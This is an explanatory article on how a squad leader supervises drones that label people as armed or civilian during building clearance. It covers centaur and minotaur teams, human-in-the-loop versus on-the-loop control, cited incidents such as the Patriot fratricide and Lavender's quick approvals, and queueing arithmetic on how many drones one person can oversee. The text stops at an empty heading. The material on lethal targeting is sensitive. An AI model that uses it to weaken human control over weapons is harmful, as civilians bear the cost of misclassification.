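# Human-drone teams in combat: how a commander supervises machine target classification

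## What a human-drone team is and what clearing a room demands of it

A human-drone team is a military unit in which soldiers work with drones, which are robots that fly or drive with nobody on board. The drones search, send back video, and often run software that labels what their sensors detect. Some carry weapons. A commander, who in an infantry squad is a sergeant in charge of about eight others, directs both the soldiers and the drones and is responsible for any force the team uses. Supervising drones adds to the commander's existing duties. It is hardest when there is little time, and few places allow less time than the inside of a building, where fighters and civilians may be in the same room.

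Military writers often call such a team a centaur, after the mythical creature with a human head and torso and a horse's body. In a centaur team, people direct machines, and each does the work it is better at. *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (Sparrow and Henschke, 2023) disputes that people will stay in charge, and predicts that many future teams will be "minotaurs", in which the machine directs the people.

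### From chess to combat

The idea of the centaur comes from chess. Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, and a year later he tried playing with a computer instead of against one. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes his first such match, played in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each man had a PC running the chess program of his choice. The programs caught tactical blunders, which freed the players to think about strategy. They also made the two men more evenly matched. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3.

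In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any mixture of people and machines. Strong players with ordinary laptops beat Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, but two American amateurs running three computers at once won the tournament. Kasparov attributed their win to a better process for working with the machines. Shoresh (2024) writes in *Modeling the Centaur* that mixed teams outperformed both the best people and the best programs across the freestyle events held from 2005 to 2008.

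Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, applied the idea to war. In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, Scharre (2015) advised armed forces to follow the example of centaur chess. By November of that year, CNAS (2015) was using "centaur warfighting" as a synonym for the human-machine teaming that Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, had made central to the Pentagon's plans for keeping its technological lead. Scharre made the argument at length in 2016, in the *Temple International & Comparative Law Journal* article "Centaur Warfighting: The False Choice of Humans vs. Automation" and in a chapter of his CNAS report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*.

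A human-drone team promises to combine the strengths of machines and people. Machines are fast, precise and reliable, but they fail, often badly, in conditions their designers did not foresee. People are slower and make more slips, but they can adapt to situations nobody planned for, make moral judgments and answer for them. Scharre distinguishes three roles a person can have in an attack: the "essential operator" makes the weapon work, for instance by steering it; the "moral agent" judges whether the force is justified; and the "fail-safe" stops the weapon when something has gone wrong. Machines can take over much of the steering, but Scharre wants people to remain moral agents and fail-safes.

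His example comes from the air war over Kosovo. On 17 April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E launched a weapon at a suspected Serbian radar, and the weapons officer steered it using the picture from a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. The officer had only this one picture to watch and had time to turn the weapon into an empty field nine seconds later, three seconds before impact.

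The chess precedent has held up less well. Kasparov had already noticed in León that the clock left him little time to consult his computer. In a footnote to the CNAS report, Scharre concedes that when a player has only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the human adds nothing to the computer and may do harm by introducing errors. He expected that threshold to lengthen as programs improved, until people added nothing however long they thought. Something close to this has happened. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes a form of the game in which players have days for a move and may use any program. Edwards had just won its world championship with two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. Strong events now regularly end with every game drawn. *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (Friedel, 2026) puts current programs at about 3600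 on the Elo rating scale, where no human has reached 2900.

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, draws a less gloomy lesson from the same history. As chess programs grew stronger, the human role shifted from choosing moves to coordinating several engines. A commander's role might similarly shift away from spotting people on a screen and toward deciding where the drones look and what their reports justify.

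Experiments outside chess also only partly support the promise. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experimental studies and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them improved performance when the person was the stronger partner and reduced it when the AI was. The same team's *AutoAnalysis* (2026) repeated the exercise with 420 papers on generative AI. Combinations beat unaided people by about half a standard deviation (0.53) and fell short of the better partner by about a third of one (−0.35). The shortfall rests on only 171 comparisons, and results varied widely between experiments, so neither figure predicts how a squad would do. Teams in which people and AI took different parts of the task tended to do better, although the researchers warn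 that this is a correlation.

If software becomes better than a sergeant at telling a rifle from a broom, adding the sergeant to the team will not necessarily make that classification more accurate. The argument for including the sergeant then has to rest on other judgments, such as whether a man with a rifle is about to surrender, and on who is answerable for the shot.

### The steps from detection to attack

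Soldiers call the steps from noticing something to attacking it the kill chain, or the "detect-to-engage" sequence. Writers divide it in different ways. John Antal, in the trade magazine European Security & Defence, uses find, fix, fire, finish and feedback. CNAS (2021) lists functions that machines can perform in the sequence, including tracking and identifying possible targets, cueing them to an operator, ranking them and timing the shot. Five steps are enough to describe the sequence, and a person can take part in any of them.

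| Step | What happens | What a person can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A sensor picks up something that may be a person or a weapon | Choose where the drone looks; watch the video |
| Classify | Software attaches a label, such as "armed person" or "civilian" | Compare the label with the picture and with other reports |
| Decide | The team settles whether to use force | Approve, refuse, or ask for another look |
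| Act | A soldier or a weapon carries out the decision | Fire, hold fire, or stop a weapon already on its way |
| Assess | The team finds out what the action did | Look again, correct the label, send help |

The label in the second row comes from target classification, in which a program assigns a category to something a sensor has detected. A machine can do this without being an autonomous weapon. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, makes this point about systems that use machine learning to find a target and define its type. These systems have autonomous functions, but an operator still chooses whether to attack.

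Much of the public debate concerns only the decide step. CNA (2018), a US research organisation that studied recent military operations for lessons about autonomous weapons, concluded that human control over the trigger pull would not adequately protect civilians. That conclusion is plausible because the steps depend on one another. A commander who controls the decision to attack can still kill the wrong person if that person was wrongly labelled earlier, when the drone had a bad viewing angle or the software classified a tool as a gun.

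Armies are also trying to shorten the whole sequence. Antal, an enthusiast for the technology, reports that the US Army completed a kill chain in 20 seconds during an experiment in Arizona in September 2020, and he treats that as a time to improve on.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human control describe a person's role in a machine's attacks. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each use of force before the machine carries it out. With a human on the loop, the machine may use force without approval, but a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine selects and attacks targets with nobody approving or watching.

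The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at military bases, keeps a human in the loop. Its radars find and track incoming rounds, and its software marks the airspace around friendly aircraft as a no-fire zone. An operator then checks each target and presses a button to authorise the shot. Scharre presented this system as a model of the centaur in the CNAS report. He also counted at least 30 countries with similar defences that can switch to an on-the-loop mode, because a large salvo would arrive faster than operators could approve each shot. If a supervised weapon loses its radio link and keeps attacking, the human is out of the loop, whatever its owners intended. This risk matters indoors because walls weaken radio signals.

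These phrases describe settings, and one weapon can have several. On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the crew of a US Patriot air-defence battery saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. The track was false, probably a product of electronic interference. An operator brought the battery to "ready", which amounted to ordering it to fire because it was in automatic mode. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. According to the CNAS report, the operator either did not know the battery was in automatic mode or had forgotten in the heat of the moment.

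*Decision advantage in cognitive warfare part 2*, from INSS, an institute of the US National Defense University, proposes having the human supervise the decision cycle from above instead of standing between the machine's analysis and its action. How far a state may go in that direction depends partly on the rules it accepts about human control.

Wherever the commander stands, they receive the machine's output through a screen, headset or other interface. Cognitive burden is the demand a task makes on attention, memory and judgment; researchers who measure it usually call it workload. Each video feed, label, alarm and radio call adds to it. Explainability is a system's ability to give its user an understandable reason for an output. Motley, in Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming*, argues that operators who cannot see why a machine reached a result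 will probably trust it less and hesitate. A drone might explain the label "armed person" by outlining the object in a man's hand that led to it, but the outline would also give the commander one more thing to look at.

### What soldiers face in a room

Clearing a building means going through it room by room until nobody inside can threaten the soldiers or the people around them. Sparrow and Henschke list this among the land warfare jobs that still require humans, because robots have trouble moving and handling things in cluttered, unpredictable surroundings. In US Army doctrine, a team of typically four soldiers enters the room, while the squad leader remains responsible for them and the rest of the squad.

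Before they go in, these soldiers may not know the shape of the room or how many people are inside. They cannot see who is armed, asleep, hiding, wounded or waiting to surrender. Even after the door opens, furniture and other people block the view, and the room may be dim and noisy. The residents are usually frightened, and frightened people run, shout and reach for things, as attackers do.

The time a soldier has to decide whether to shoot depends on distance, light and what the other person is doing. Someone running at five metres a second crosses a four-metre room in less than one second, and someone walking takes about three. A person who already has a gun in hand can shoot without crossing the room. In the time available, the soldier has to find the person's hands, recognise what is in them and judge what the person means to do. Mistaking a bystander for an attacker can get the bystander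 killed, and the opposite mistake can get the soldier or someone else in the room killed.

In a bedroom, approving a shot can take as long as crossing the floor. The officer over Kosovo had nine seconds, and the Army's fast kill chain in Arizona took twenty. This is a hard case for one of Scharre's own arguments. In the CNAS report, he doubts that armies need fully autonomous weapons against people, because attackers on foot move slowly enough that the time a defender takes to authorise a shot makes little difference. He is surely right about attacks across open ground.

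Supervision depends on the time budget, the seconds between a machine's detection and the moment when a decision comes too late. The budget may be a second or two if the first detection happens when a soldier and a stranger come face to face, but much longer if a drone finds the stranger while the soldiers are still at the other end of the house.

### What drones add indoors

Indoor drones are attractive because they provide that earlier look. *Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) describes an experimental US Army platoon of 18 soldiers equipped with flying drones, armed ground vehicles and four-legged robots. When a mission called for it, the operators of the four-legged robots joined the lead squad of a rifle platoon as it entered and cleared a building, and told the squad at once what was behind a wall or up a flight of stairs. These robots carried no weapons, and each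 needed its own operator. The account comes from people promoting the concept, but it acknowledges that soldiers in the lead rifle platoon often failed to use the time robots could gain them. In exercises they often opened fire too early, before the ground robots could make first contact with the enemy, which was the purpose of sending robots ahead.

*FlyMeThrough* (2025) used ordinary commercial drones to map building interiors in three dimensions, under easier civilian conditions and with building managers supporting the flights. Five managers and five occupants then added annotations, with individual success rates from 76 to 100 percent. A map like this could show soldiers where the rooms are but not who is in them now, and soldiers entering a hostile building would have no manager to help with the flight.

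*Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (2024) reports a field trial with firefighters that came closer to a live search. Two drones were in the air a minute after the alarm. One gave an overview from above and addressed bystanders through a loudspeaker while the other searched for victims. A "drone officer" stood beside each incident commander, followed the video on a handheld device, evaluated it and passed the information on. This spared the commanders' attention, since they did not watch the video themselves, but it required another person and another handover. A fire crew looking for victims also has an easier task than soldiers do, because it wants to reach everyone it finds, while soldiers have to know what kind of person they have found.

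### An invented house

In a hypothetical example, a house has six rooms and twelve people in it, three of whom are fighters. A squad arrives with six drones, one for each room, and software labels each person the cameras pick up as "armed person" or "civilian". One squad leader must approve any use of force, so there is a human in the loop. The squad leader doesn't know how many people are inside or how many of them are fighters.

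A drone enters the back bedroom and its camera picks up a man beside the bed. The software labels him "armed person". The label appears on the squad leader's screen while a second drone is sending pictures of two people in the kitchen and a soldier is talking on the radio. The squad leader has to find the right picture, judge whether the object is a weapon and whether the man is a threat, and answer before the soldiers reach the bedroom door or the man comes through it. If all twelve labels arrived within one minute, the squad leader would have an average of five seconds for each person in the house and no time left to attend to the squad.

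## Dividing the work between the commander and the machines

Before the squad in the example house sends its drones in, its leader must decide which jobs the machines will do. The jobs are moving the drones, searching the rooms, labelling the people in them, deciding whether to use force, and entering. For each job, a soldier can operate the machine by remote control, the machine can propose a step and wait for a person to approve it (human in the loop), or the machine can act while a person watches and can stop it (human on the loop). These terms usually concern the use of force, but the same choice exists for ordinary jobs such as flying down a corridor.

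### The arrangements in the example house

The table gives the main reason for choosing each arrangement in the house.

| Task | Remote control | Machine proposes, person approves | Machine acts, person may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the drones | A pilot can back away from a frightened resident | The squad leader can keep drones out of rooms that soldiers are about to enter | Six drones can fly at once without six pilots |
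| Searching | A soldier can follow a hunch, such as a wardrobe that stands ajar | The squad leader can send the next drone where the soldiers need it most | The drones can look into all six rooms within a few seconds |
| Labelling | A soldier who knows the area may recognise a tool or a uniform | A person can catch a bad label before it spreads | Every soldier sees a warning at once |
| Deciding on force | The person who fires has watched the target throughout | The drone holds fire until the squad leader has looked | The drone can fire before a fighter does |
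| Entering | An operator can stop the robot at the threshold and listen | The squad leader chooses the moment when the residents learn of the squad | A robot can go in first without tying up a soldier |

Remote control takes the most people. A squad of nine that flew all six drones by hand would have three soldiers left, one fewer than the usual entry team. Having the drones act only with approval requires fewer pilots but uses up the squad leader's attention, which would be wasted if a drone needed permission at every doorway. A mistake in flying or searching usually means losing a drone or a few seconds, so it makes most sense to let the machines do those jobs without approval.

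Force is different because the squad leader may be busy when a decision is needed. Suppose the drone in the back bedroom is armed and its software has labelled the man beside the bed "armed person" while the squad leader is looking at the kitchen. If the drone needs approval, it holds fire, and a fighter may use the delay to shoot a soldier. If it attacks unless somebody stops it, it kills the man, whether or not he is a fighter. Nine of the twelve people in the house are not fighters, so letting the drone attack unless stopped would require labels that are almost never wrong.

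### Machines that direct soldiers

The philosophers Sparrow and Henschke doubt that the arrangement in the table, with people directing the machines, will last. They start from an old surprise in AI research: computers soon managed much that people find hard, such as chess, while robots still struggle with things a small child does without thinking, such as crossing a messy room. They argue that armies have been slow to notice this because their best-known robots fly, and the air has few obstacles. On land, an army can more easily replace the person who picks the targets than the person who carries and loads the ammunition. In Amazon's warehouses, software already determines what to fetch and from where, and people fetch it.

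The US Army has asked industry for target-detection software and an AI "battlefield assistant" to go into infantry soldiers' headsets. At first, the software would only advise. But people tend to trust a reliable machine too much, and Sparrow and Henschke add that soldiers would often be right to defer, because the software can combine several sensors while a soldier sees from one spot. Once the software performs well enough, soldiers who overrule it endanger themselves and everyone near them. Its advice then has the force of an order, although nobody decided to put a machine in command. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that C-RAM, Scharre's model centaur, is already a minotaur because its operator is unlikely to contradict it.

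They worry that sending people to their deaths on a machine's orders may treat them as mere tools, and that bereaved parents would want to know whom to blame. They weigh these concerns against fewer deaths from friendly fire and the likelihood that minotaurs (teams led by machines) would beat centaurs (teams led by humans) in battle.

Room clearing partly fits Sparrow and Henschke's argument, because the drones can see into six rooms while a soldier in the corridor sees a closed door. If the headset shows an armed person to the left of that door, the soldier will enter facing left. But room clearing fits badly with their view that machines can often choose targets because the setting makes the choice easy. In some battles every enemy tank or submarine is a legitimate target, but no such rule covers the people in a house.

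Ryseff (2024), an analyst at the research organisation RAND, argues in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* that humans should lead because war depends on tacit knowledge and context that no data set fully captures. Software may find a battalion's vehicles in a photograph but be unable to work out why their commander put them there. Ryseff concedes that people often work so badly with AI that the team does worse than the AI would alone, and he wants developers to build machines that do what people cannot. A detector that finds only a few roadside bombs is more useful than one that finds many, if soldiers would have missed those few and spotted the many themselves. In the house, a sensor that picks up somebody behind a partition adds far more than software that recognises a rifle lying on a bed the soldier can already see.

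Ryseff's reply works best for decisions made before the squad reaches the door. Which house to clear, whether to clear it at all, and whether to call to the residents first depend on purpose and local knowledge, and there is usually time to think. Evidence from the field also favours people as planners. At a US Army exercise in April 2026, software processed 25,000 battlefield reports for a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, but the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, found large language models poor at working out courses of action because they did not understand three-dimensional space (quoted in News Anyway, *US Army's 101st Airborne Tested a Robotic Combined Arms Breach at JRTC*, 2026). That is one officer's judgement of the models his brigade had that spring, and it may not hold for long.

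The appeal to tacit knowledge is weaker at the door itself, because soldiers need time to use what they know. A soldier with only a second or two will probably follow the cue in the headset. The same squad can therefore be a centaur during planning, when humans direct the machines, and a minotaur in the doorway, when the machines direct the humans. Sparrow and Henschke acknowledge that their contrast is overdrawn, and say that whether a team is a centaur or a minotaur depends on where one draws its boundary.

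Peter Layton, in RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (2025), argues that designers can and should set the balance deliberately. As a warning, he cites Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected members of Hamas for attack. People had to approve each target, but they reportedly came to trust the system quickly and often gave approval after only 20 seconds. That is still several times longer than the squad leader in the house has for each label.

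### Keeping moral decisions with people

In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO divide the work of a military team by the kind of decision instead of the relative skill of people and machines. They propose that people make all the moral decisions. A moral decision is one that affects human values, such as life, safety or privacy, either directly or through what somebody does later because of it. Machines may carry out moral decisions that people have already made, and may do other work, such as walking or flying, on their own.

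The rule applies only if the person has enough time and information to decide. If a system suddenly hands someone an impossible choice, it only shifts the blame for its designers' mistakes onto that person.

Much therefore depends on when people decide. In real-time control, a person decides as the problem arises, knowing the situation but perhaps lacking the time to think. In prior control, a person decides beforehand, with more time and less knowledge. The Dutch group recommends making moral decisions as early as possible and leaving room for late corrections. It offers a set of "team design patterns", which are reusable ways to divide a job, and several of them apply to the house:

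- The drone works alone until a person notices that a moral question has come up, and the person then takes over. This spares the squad leader little, because somebody has to keep watching.
- The squad leader settles the moral question in advance, for instance by forbidding the drones to attack anyone indoors, and the drones keep to that.
- The drone itself recognises that a moral question has come up and calls a person. This saves attention, but only if the software can tell when a civilian is present, which is the very thing the squad leader may doubt.

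The group also suggests confining armed ground robots to open battlefields and banning them in towns, where civilians are more likely to be present. This restriction would decide much of what the table above covers before any squad set out.

The researchers put eight soldiers on a treadmill in virtual reality to get their views of such teams. The scenario followed an explosion in a block of flats, with teams of three soldiers and five unarmed robot dogs. In one variant, a robot searched a house semi-autonomously. Some participants felt less in control when they did not know what an out-of-sight robot was doing, and they found it difficult to tell friend from foe. They also noticed that a camera 70 centimetres above the floor misses things that a standing person would see. They valued human control but did not want constant requests for approval, a conflict the researchers proposed to resolve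 by deciding more in advance. With eight participants and imagined robots, the trial provides early opinions but does not measure performance.

### Whether "hostile" is already a moral decision

The Dutch group's definition makes it hard to leave the label "hostile" to a machine. Van Diggelen's team gives the example of software that sorts contacts into friendly and hostile, leading somebody further down the chain to use force. The chapter goes further and rules out any autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Read literally, this would forbid every label, and even a drone's choice of which room to search first. Yet the chapter also accepts software that predicts risks or compares options while a person decides.

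The group's examples show why the line is hard to draw. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made at launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain type of ship makes slightly more of the decision itself, and an unmanned boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat makes more still. The group concludes that experts must judge how much freedom a machine has in interpreting its instructions.

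The labels a machine might give a man in the house involve different amounts of interpretation. "Long object in right hand" describes the image, while "armed person" interprets the object as a weapon. "Hostile" adds a judgement about the man's intent, which a soldier may take as permission to shoot, but he may be a householder who picked up a rifle because strangers broke down the door. "Civilian" is also a judgement, about his legal status. He may be a fighter who has put down his rifle, and a soldier who wrongly relies on the label may die.

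So labelling someone "hostile" or "armed person" is a moral decision if the squad treats the label as settling whether to shoot. Restricting the software to descriptions leaves the judgement with the squad leader, who needs a second or two to make it. Even then, a developer who has never seen the house has made part of the decision in advance by choosing how sure the software must be before it reports a weapon. That choice is a form of prior control, and it also determines how many brooms the software will report as rifles.

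### What armies have tried

The US Army's experimental robotics platoon relied heavily on remote control, so it needed many operators. According to Young and Winstead, four of its 18 members formed the headquarters, five worked with the larger drones and nine with the ground robots. Each of the three armed ground vehicles needed an operator and a gunner, and the operators of the two robot dogs could fly small scout drones only while the dogs stood idle. All 18 were infantry soldiers, the equivalent of two rifle squads, and Young and Winstead describe this as the smallest crew thought to be workable. Training was short, though, as soldiers could use all the equipment after a week and had mastered it, including repairs, after about two.

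Robots may free some of those people. General James Rainey, then head of Army Futures Command, told Military Times (2023) that each stretcher now takes four soldiers to carry, but one robot could carry four stretchers with a medic beside it. By that count, the robot would free 16 soldiers when a squad has four wounded.

Opinions differ on who should operate the machines. An article from the Association of the US Army (AUSA) argues that rifle squads are already physically and mentally overloaded, and that dedicated operators should form a separate platoon so that squads keep their riflemen. In a spring 2026 exercise in Lithuania, soldiers already in the unit took on the new duties instead, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Project Flytrap 5.0 Puts Emerging Tech in Warfighters' Hands* (2026). One of them, an infantryman who drove a supply robot, said while preparing for the mock battle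 that it was very easy to use. An officer involved in planning the US Army's future robot units said in a talk reported by The Washington Times (2025) that the planners want to standardise controls across machines to keep the cognitive burden on soldiers low.

The trials of 2026 were bigger. *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* (Hürriyet Daily News) describes more than 90 technologies on trial in California in July. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) reports a live-fire demonstration in November that combined drone strikes, ground robots and missiles. The clearest success was the 101st Airborne's in April. According to News Anyway, drones struck bunkers, machine-gun nests and barbed wire, and two ground robots full of explosives then cleared the remaining mines and obstacles, all before the first rifleman arrived. Bell put the total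 at 35 drones and just over 100 pounds of explosive, and said it cost less than three artillery barrages. But there is usually little doubt that a bunker or a coil of wire in an enemy position is a target, so the result is much stronger evidence of the machines' ability to go first than of their ability to tell people apart.

HuffPost Greece's *Τα ρομπότ δεν ματώνουν* ("Robots Don't Bleed") describes a Chinese exercise in a mock town with multi-storey buildings, where drones and explosive-laden robots opened the entry points and infantry moved in coordination with them. The article quotes Robert Tollast of RUSI, who thinks ground robots save lives but probably struggle to hold territory. People are also needed to search residents and detain suspects, since, as Dutch soldiers pointed out, their robot dog cannot handcuff anyone.

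### XTEND's building-entry drones

XTEND, an Israeli drone maker, has shifted the operator's job from flying the drone toward approving its targets. Janes described the company's earlier Xtender as an indoor scout that one operator flew with goggles and a hand controller. By 2025 XTEND was training what its chief executive, Aviv Shapira, called "AI pilots", including one to place a charge on a door or window and open it. Shapira told Osborn (2025), in *Warrior talk to Israeli-based XTEND about AI-Enabled Drones*, that AI could find the building, break in and reach a person, and that the drone would then prompt its supervisor with "hey, is this a target?"

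Shapira is a developer describing a product he is selling, and he blurs the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. He said that a human is always in the loop, but then described "a human in the loop to abort the mission". A person who can only abort is on the loop. If the squad leader is looking elsewhere when the drone finds the man in the bedroom, a drone that needs approval will leave him alive, while one that attacks unless told to abort will kill him.

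XTEND (2025) announced a multi-million-dollar US contract for close-quarters attack drones in November 2025, and told The Robot Report that a single operator can launch and control several of its drones. In i24NEWS's *Drones, AI and modern warfare*, Shapira claims that the technology has already prevented casualties by reducing the need for soldiers to fight at close quarters, but the article gives no figures. He also has a commercial interest in sounding optimistic. *A Warm Welcome for Xtend* (Habib Valdhorn, 2026) reports that the company listed on the New York stock market in September 2026 at a value of $1.5 billion.

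### Whether a pair beats its better member

Having a supervisor check a drone's target classifications is useful only if the supervisor's answers improve on the drone's, and experiments give reason to doubt that they will. In a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI outperformed unaided people by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did worse by 0.23 than the better of the person or the AI working alone. This shortfall was slightly larger, at 0.27, in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as a squad leader does with "shoot" and "hold fire". In more than 95 percent of the systems reviewed, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, as happens when a supervisor approves a drone's classifications.

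One set of experiments in the review suggests why results differ. Participants received advice from an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. When they sorted pictures of birds, they scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the advice. When they had to spot fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the advice, which was worse than the AI alone. The review's explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore a machine. A sergeant who can see the man's hands clearly may therefore improve on the machine's accuracy, but one working from a dim picture taken at a bad angle is more likely to reduce it.

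The average loss may depend on which studies one counts. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall effect among its studies from 2022 and 2023. But the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues found an average loss in almost entirely different, newer studies. The update leaves out simple classifiers, though a small drone may carry one. AI agents reviewed the papers for the update, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

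Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, work out when a pair can win at all. The central quantity is the error correlation, which measures how far the person and the machine go wrong on the same cases. Suppose that the squad leader and the software each label 80 people out of 100 correctly. The share that both get wrong is

*P*(both wrong) = *e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*),

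where *e* is the error rate of each, here 0.2, and *ρ* is the error correlation. If their errors are unrelated (*ρ* = 0), both are wrong about 4 people and they disagree about 32. Someone who always picked the right side in a disagreement would get 96 right. If *ρ* is 0.8, both are wrong about roughly 17 people and they disagree about only 6, so even perfect choices would bring the score to just 83. Choosing by coin toss leaves the pair at 80 in both cases.

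In practice, whoever chooses between two team members' answers has only each member's confidence to go by. Guo and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, no rule based on answers and confidence can be more accurate than the better member alone once the correlation between the two members' errors passes a threshold. Their simple formula for that threshold is an approximation for equal partners whose accuracy is near chance. Their model's predictions of team accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the results of 4,000 pairings of people and AI models that sorted images into 16 categories.

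In the house, a squad leader who checks a label against the same dim picture that misled the software will tend to make the same mistake. A soldier at the window or a second drone in the doorway is more likely to misjudge different people than the software does. The theorem also does not cover teams that produce new answers together, so it sets no limit on what a squad might gain by asking for another look, if there is time.

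Giving people and machines separate jobs avoids having to reconcile two judgments of the same image, but few researchers have tested this approach directly. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 review fixed in advance which parts of a task the person and the AI would do. On average, those teams outperformed the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.22 standard deviations, with a margin of error from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87.

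## How many drones and video feeds one person can supervise

Rechecking a doubtful label takes time, and the squad leader in the example house may have to recheck labels from all six drones in the same minute. Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise at a required level of performance. Published figures range from one drone to 174 robots, mainly because the people in the experiments had very different jobs. Some steered each machine or watched its video, while others sent whole groups across a town with a single command.

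### Working out the fan-out

In 2003 the computer scientists Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived fan-out from two quantities. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long a person needs to bring it back to that level. One of their examples is a simple robot that drives in a given direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits for instructions. Suppose it drives for 50 seconds on average and a person needs 10 seconds to redirect it. While it drives, the person has time to redirect five others, so the fan-out is six:

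fan-out = *NT*/*IT* + 1.

The 1 stands for the robot that has the person's attention. A pilot who steers a drone by hand can hardly neglect it, so the neglect time is close to zero and the fan-out is close to one.

According to the formula, designers can raise the fan-out by making robots more independent or quicker to instruct. Olsen and Goodrich warn that these aims can conflict. A robot that took its orders in formal logic might work alone for a long time, but writing the orders would use up the time its independence saved. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, but doesn't help a squad that needs results quickly. Trust matters too, because people who distrust a robot step in sooner than they need to. Each added robot also tends to lengthen the interaction time for the others, since the person has to remember what each one was doing.

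Most of the interaction is thinking, so an observer cannot time it directly. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead measured the fan-out and how long the robots stayed active, and calculated the interaction time from those.

The formula also leaves out waiting. A person can solve only one complex problem at a time, so a drone that needs help may have to wait its turn, or wait until somebody notices that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time (*WT*) to the formula:

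fan-out = *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1.

Cummings and Mitchell used a simulation in which one person supervised four unmanned aircraft attacking air defences. The routes and targets were planned in advance. The operator changed the plan when something unexpected happened and, in some versions, gave the commands to arm and fire. Including the time aircraft spent waiting for the operator lowered the predicted fan-out, the number of aircraft one person can supervise, by up to 67 percent. The largest share of the waiting came from problems the operator had not noticed. Even in a highly automated version, in which the aircraft acted unless the operator stepped in, the prediction fell by 36 percent. A person on the loop has less to do than a person in the loop, but still has to notice when to intervene. Cummings and Mitchell regard even the corrected figure as an upper limit.

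### How long an alert waits

Suppose each of the six drones in the house raises an alert every 60 seconds on average, because it has found somebody or somebody has moved, and the squad leader takes an average of 8 seconds to review each alert. Reviews then take an average of 48 seconds a minute, or 80 percent of the squad leader's time. Each drone needs attention for 8 seconds and can operate without it for the other 52, which gives a fan-out of 7.5 by the original formula, so six drones look manageable.

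The trouble is that alerts do not arrive at even intervals. Two or three may come together, followed by a lull in which the squad leader has nothing to review. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average wait when alerts arrive at random and reviews vary randomly in length:

average wait = *s* × *b*/(1 − *b*),

where *s* is the average review time and *b* is the fraction of the time the squad leader is busy. With six drones, the average alert waits 8 × 0.8/0.2 = 32 seconds before the squad leader looks at it. With three drones it waits about 5 seconds, so halving the number of drones cuts the wait to a sixth.

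| Drones | Time the squad leader is busy | Average wait before a review | Alerts answered within 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 1 second | 89% |
| 3 | 40% | 5 seconds | 78% |
| 5 | 67% | 16 seconds | 57% |
| 6 | 80% | 32 seconds | 39% |
| 7 | 93% | 112 seconds | 15% |

The last column includes the review itself. Twenty seconds might be a realistic time limit when a drone finds a man at the far end of the house. If a soldier is already in the man's doorway, the limit is a second or two, and the commander can't supervise even one drone in that time because the review alone takes eight seconds.

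Including the waits in Cummings and Mitchell's formula lowers the fan-out from 7.5 to about four. With four drones, an alert waits about 9 seconds, and 52/(8 + 9) + 1 is about four. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. A squad leader who is busy 80 percent of the time would probably review alerts more slowly or less accurately, and slower reviews lengthen the queue. The squad leader would also have only the other 20 percent of the time to direct eight soldiers.

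These numbers rest on simplifying assumptions:

- Alerts arrive independently of one another, and the drones go on raising them at the same rate while earlier ones wait.
- Most reviews are short and a few are long. If every review took exactly 8 seconds, the average wait with six drones would be 16 seconds instead of 32.
- The squad leader takes alerts in order of arrival, forgets none and does nothing else while any are waiting.
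- The search lasts long enough for the queue to settle at its average length.

A real search would violate all of these assumptions. When soldiers force a door, people in several rooms may move at once and trigger alerts together. If all six drones raised an alert at the same moment, the last alert would wait 40 seconds. The search may also end too soon for averages to be meaningful.

The squad leader could shorten the most dangerous waits by reviewing "armed person" alerts first. If a quarter of the alerts carry that label, their average wait drops from 32 seconds to 8, while the average for the others rises to 40. But a fighter whom the software has labelled "civilian" then waits behind them. Longer reviews also increase the wait. If reading the drone's explanation for each label added one second per review, the average wait with six drones would rise from 32 seconds to 81.

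### Measuring workload

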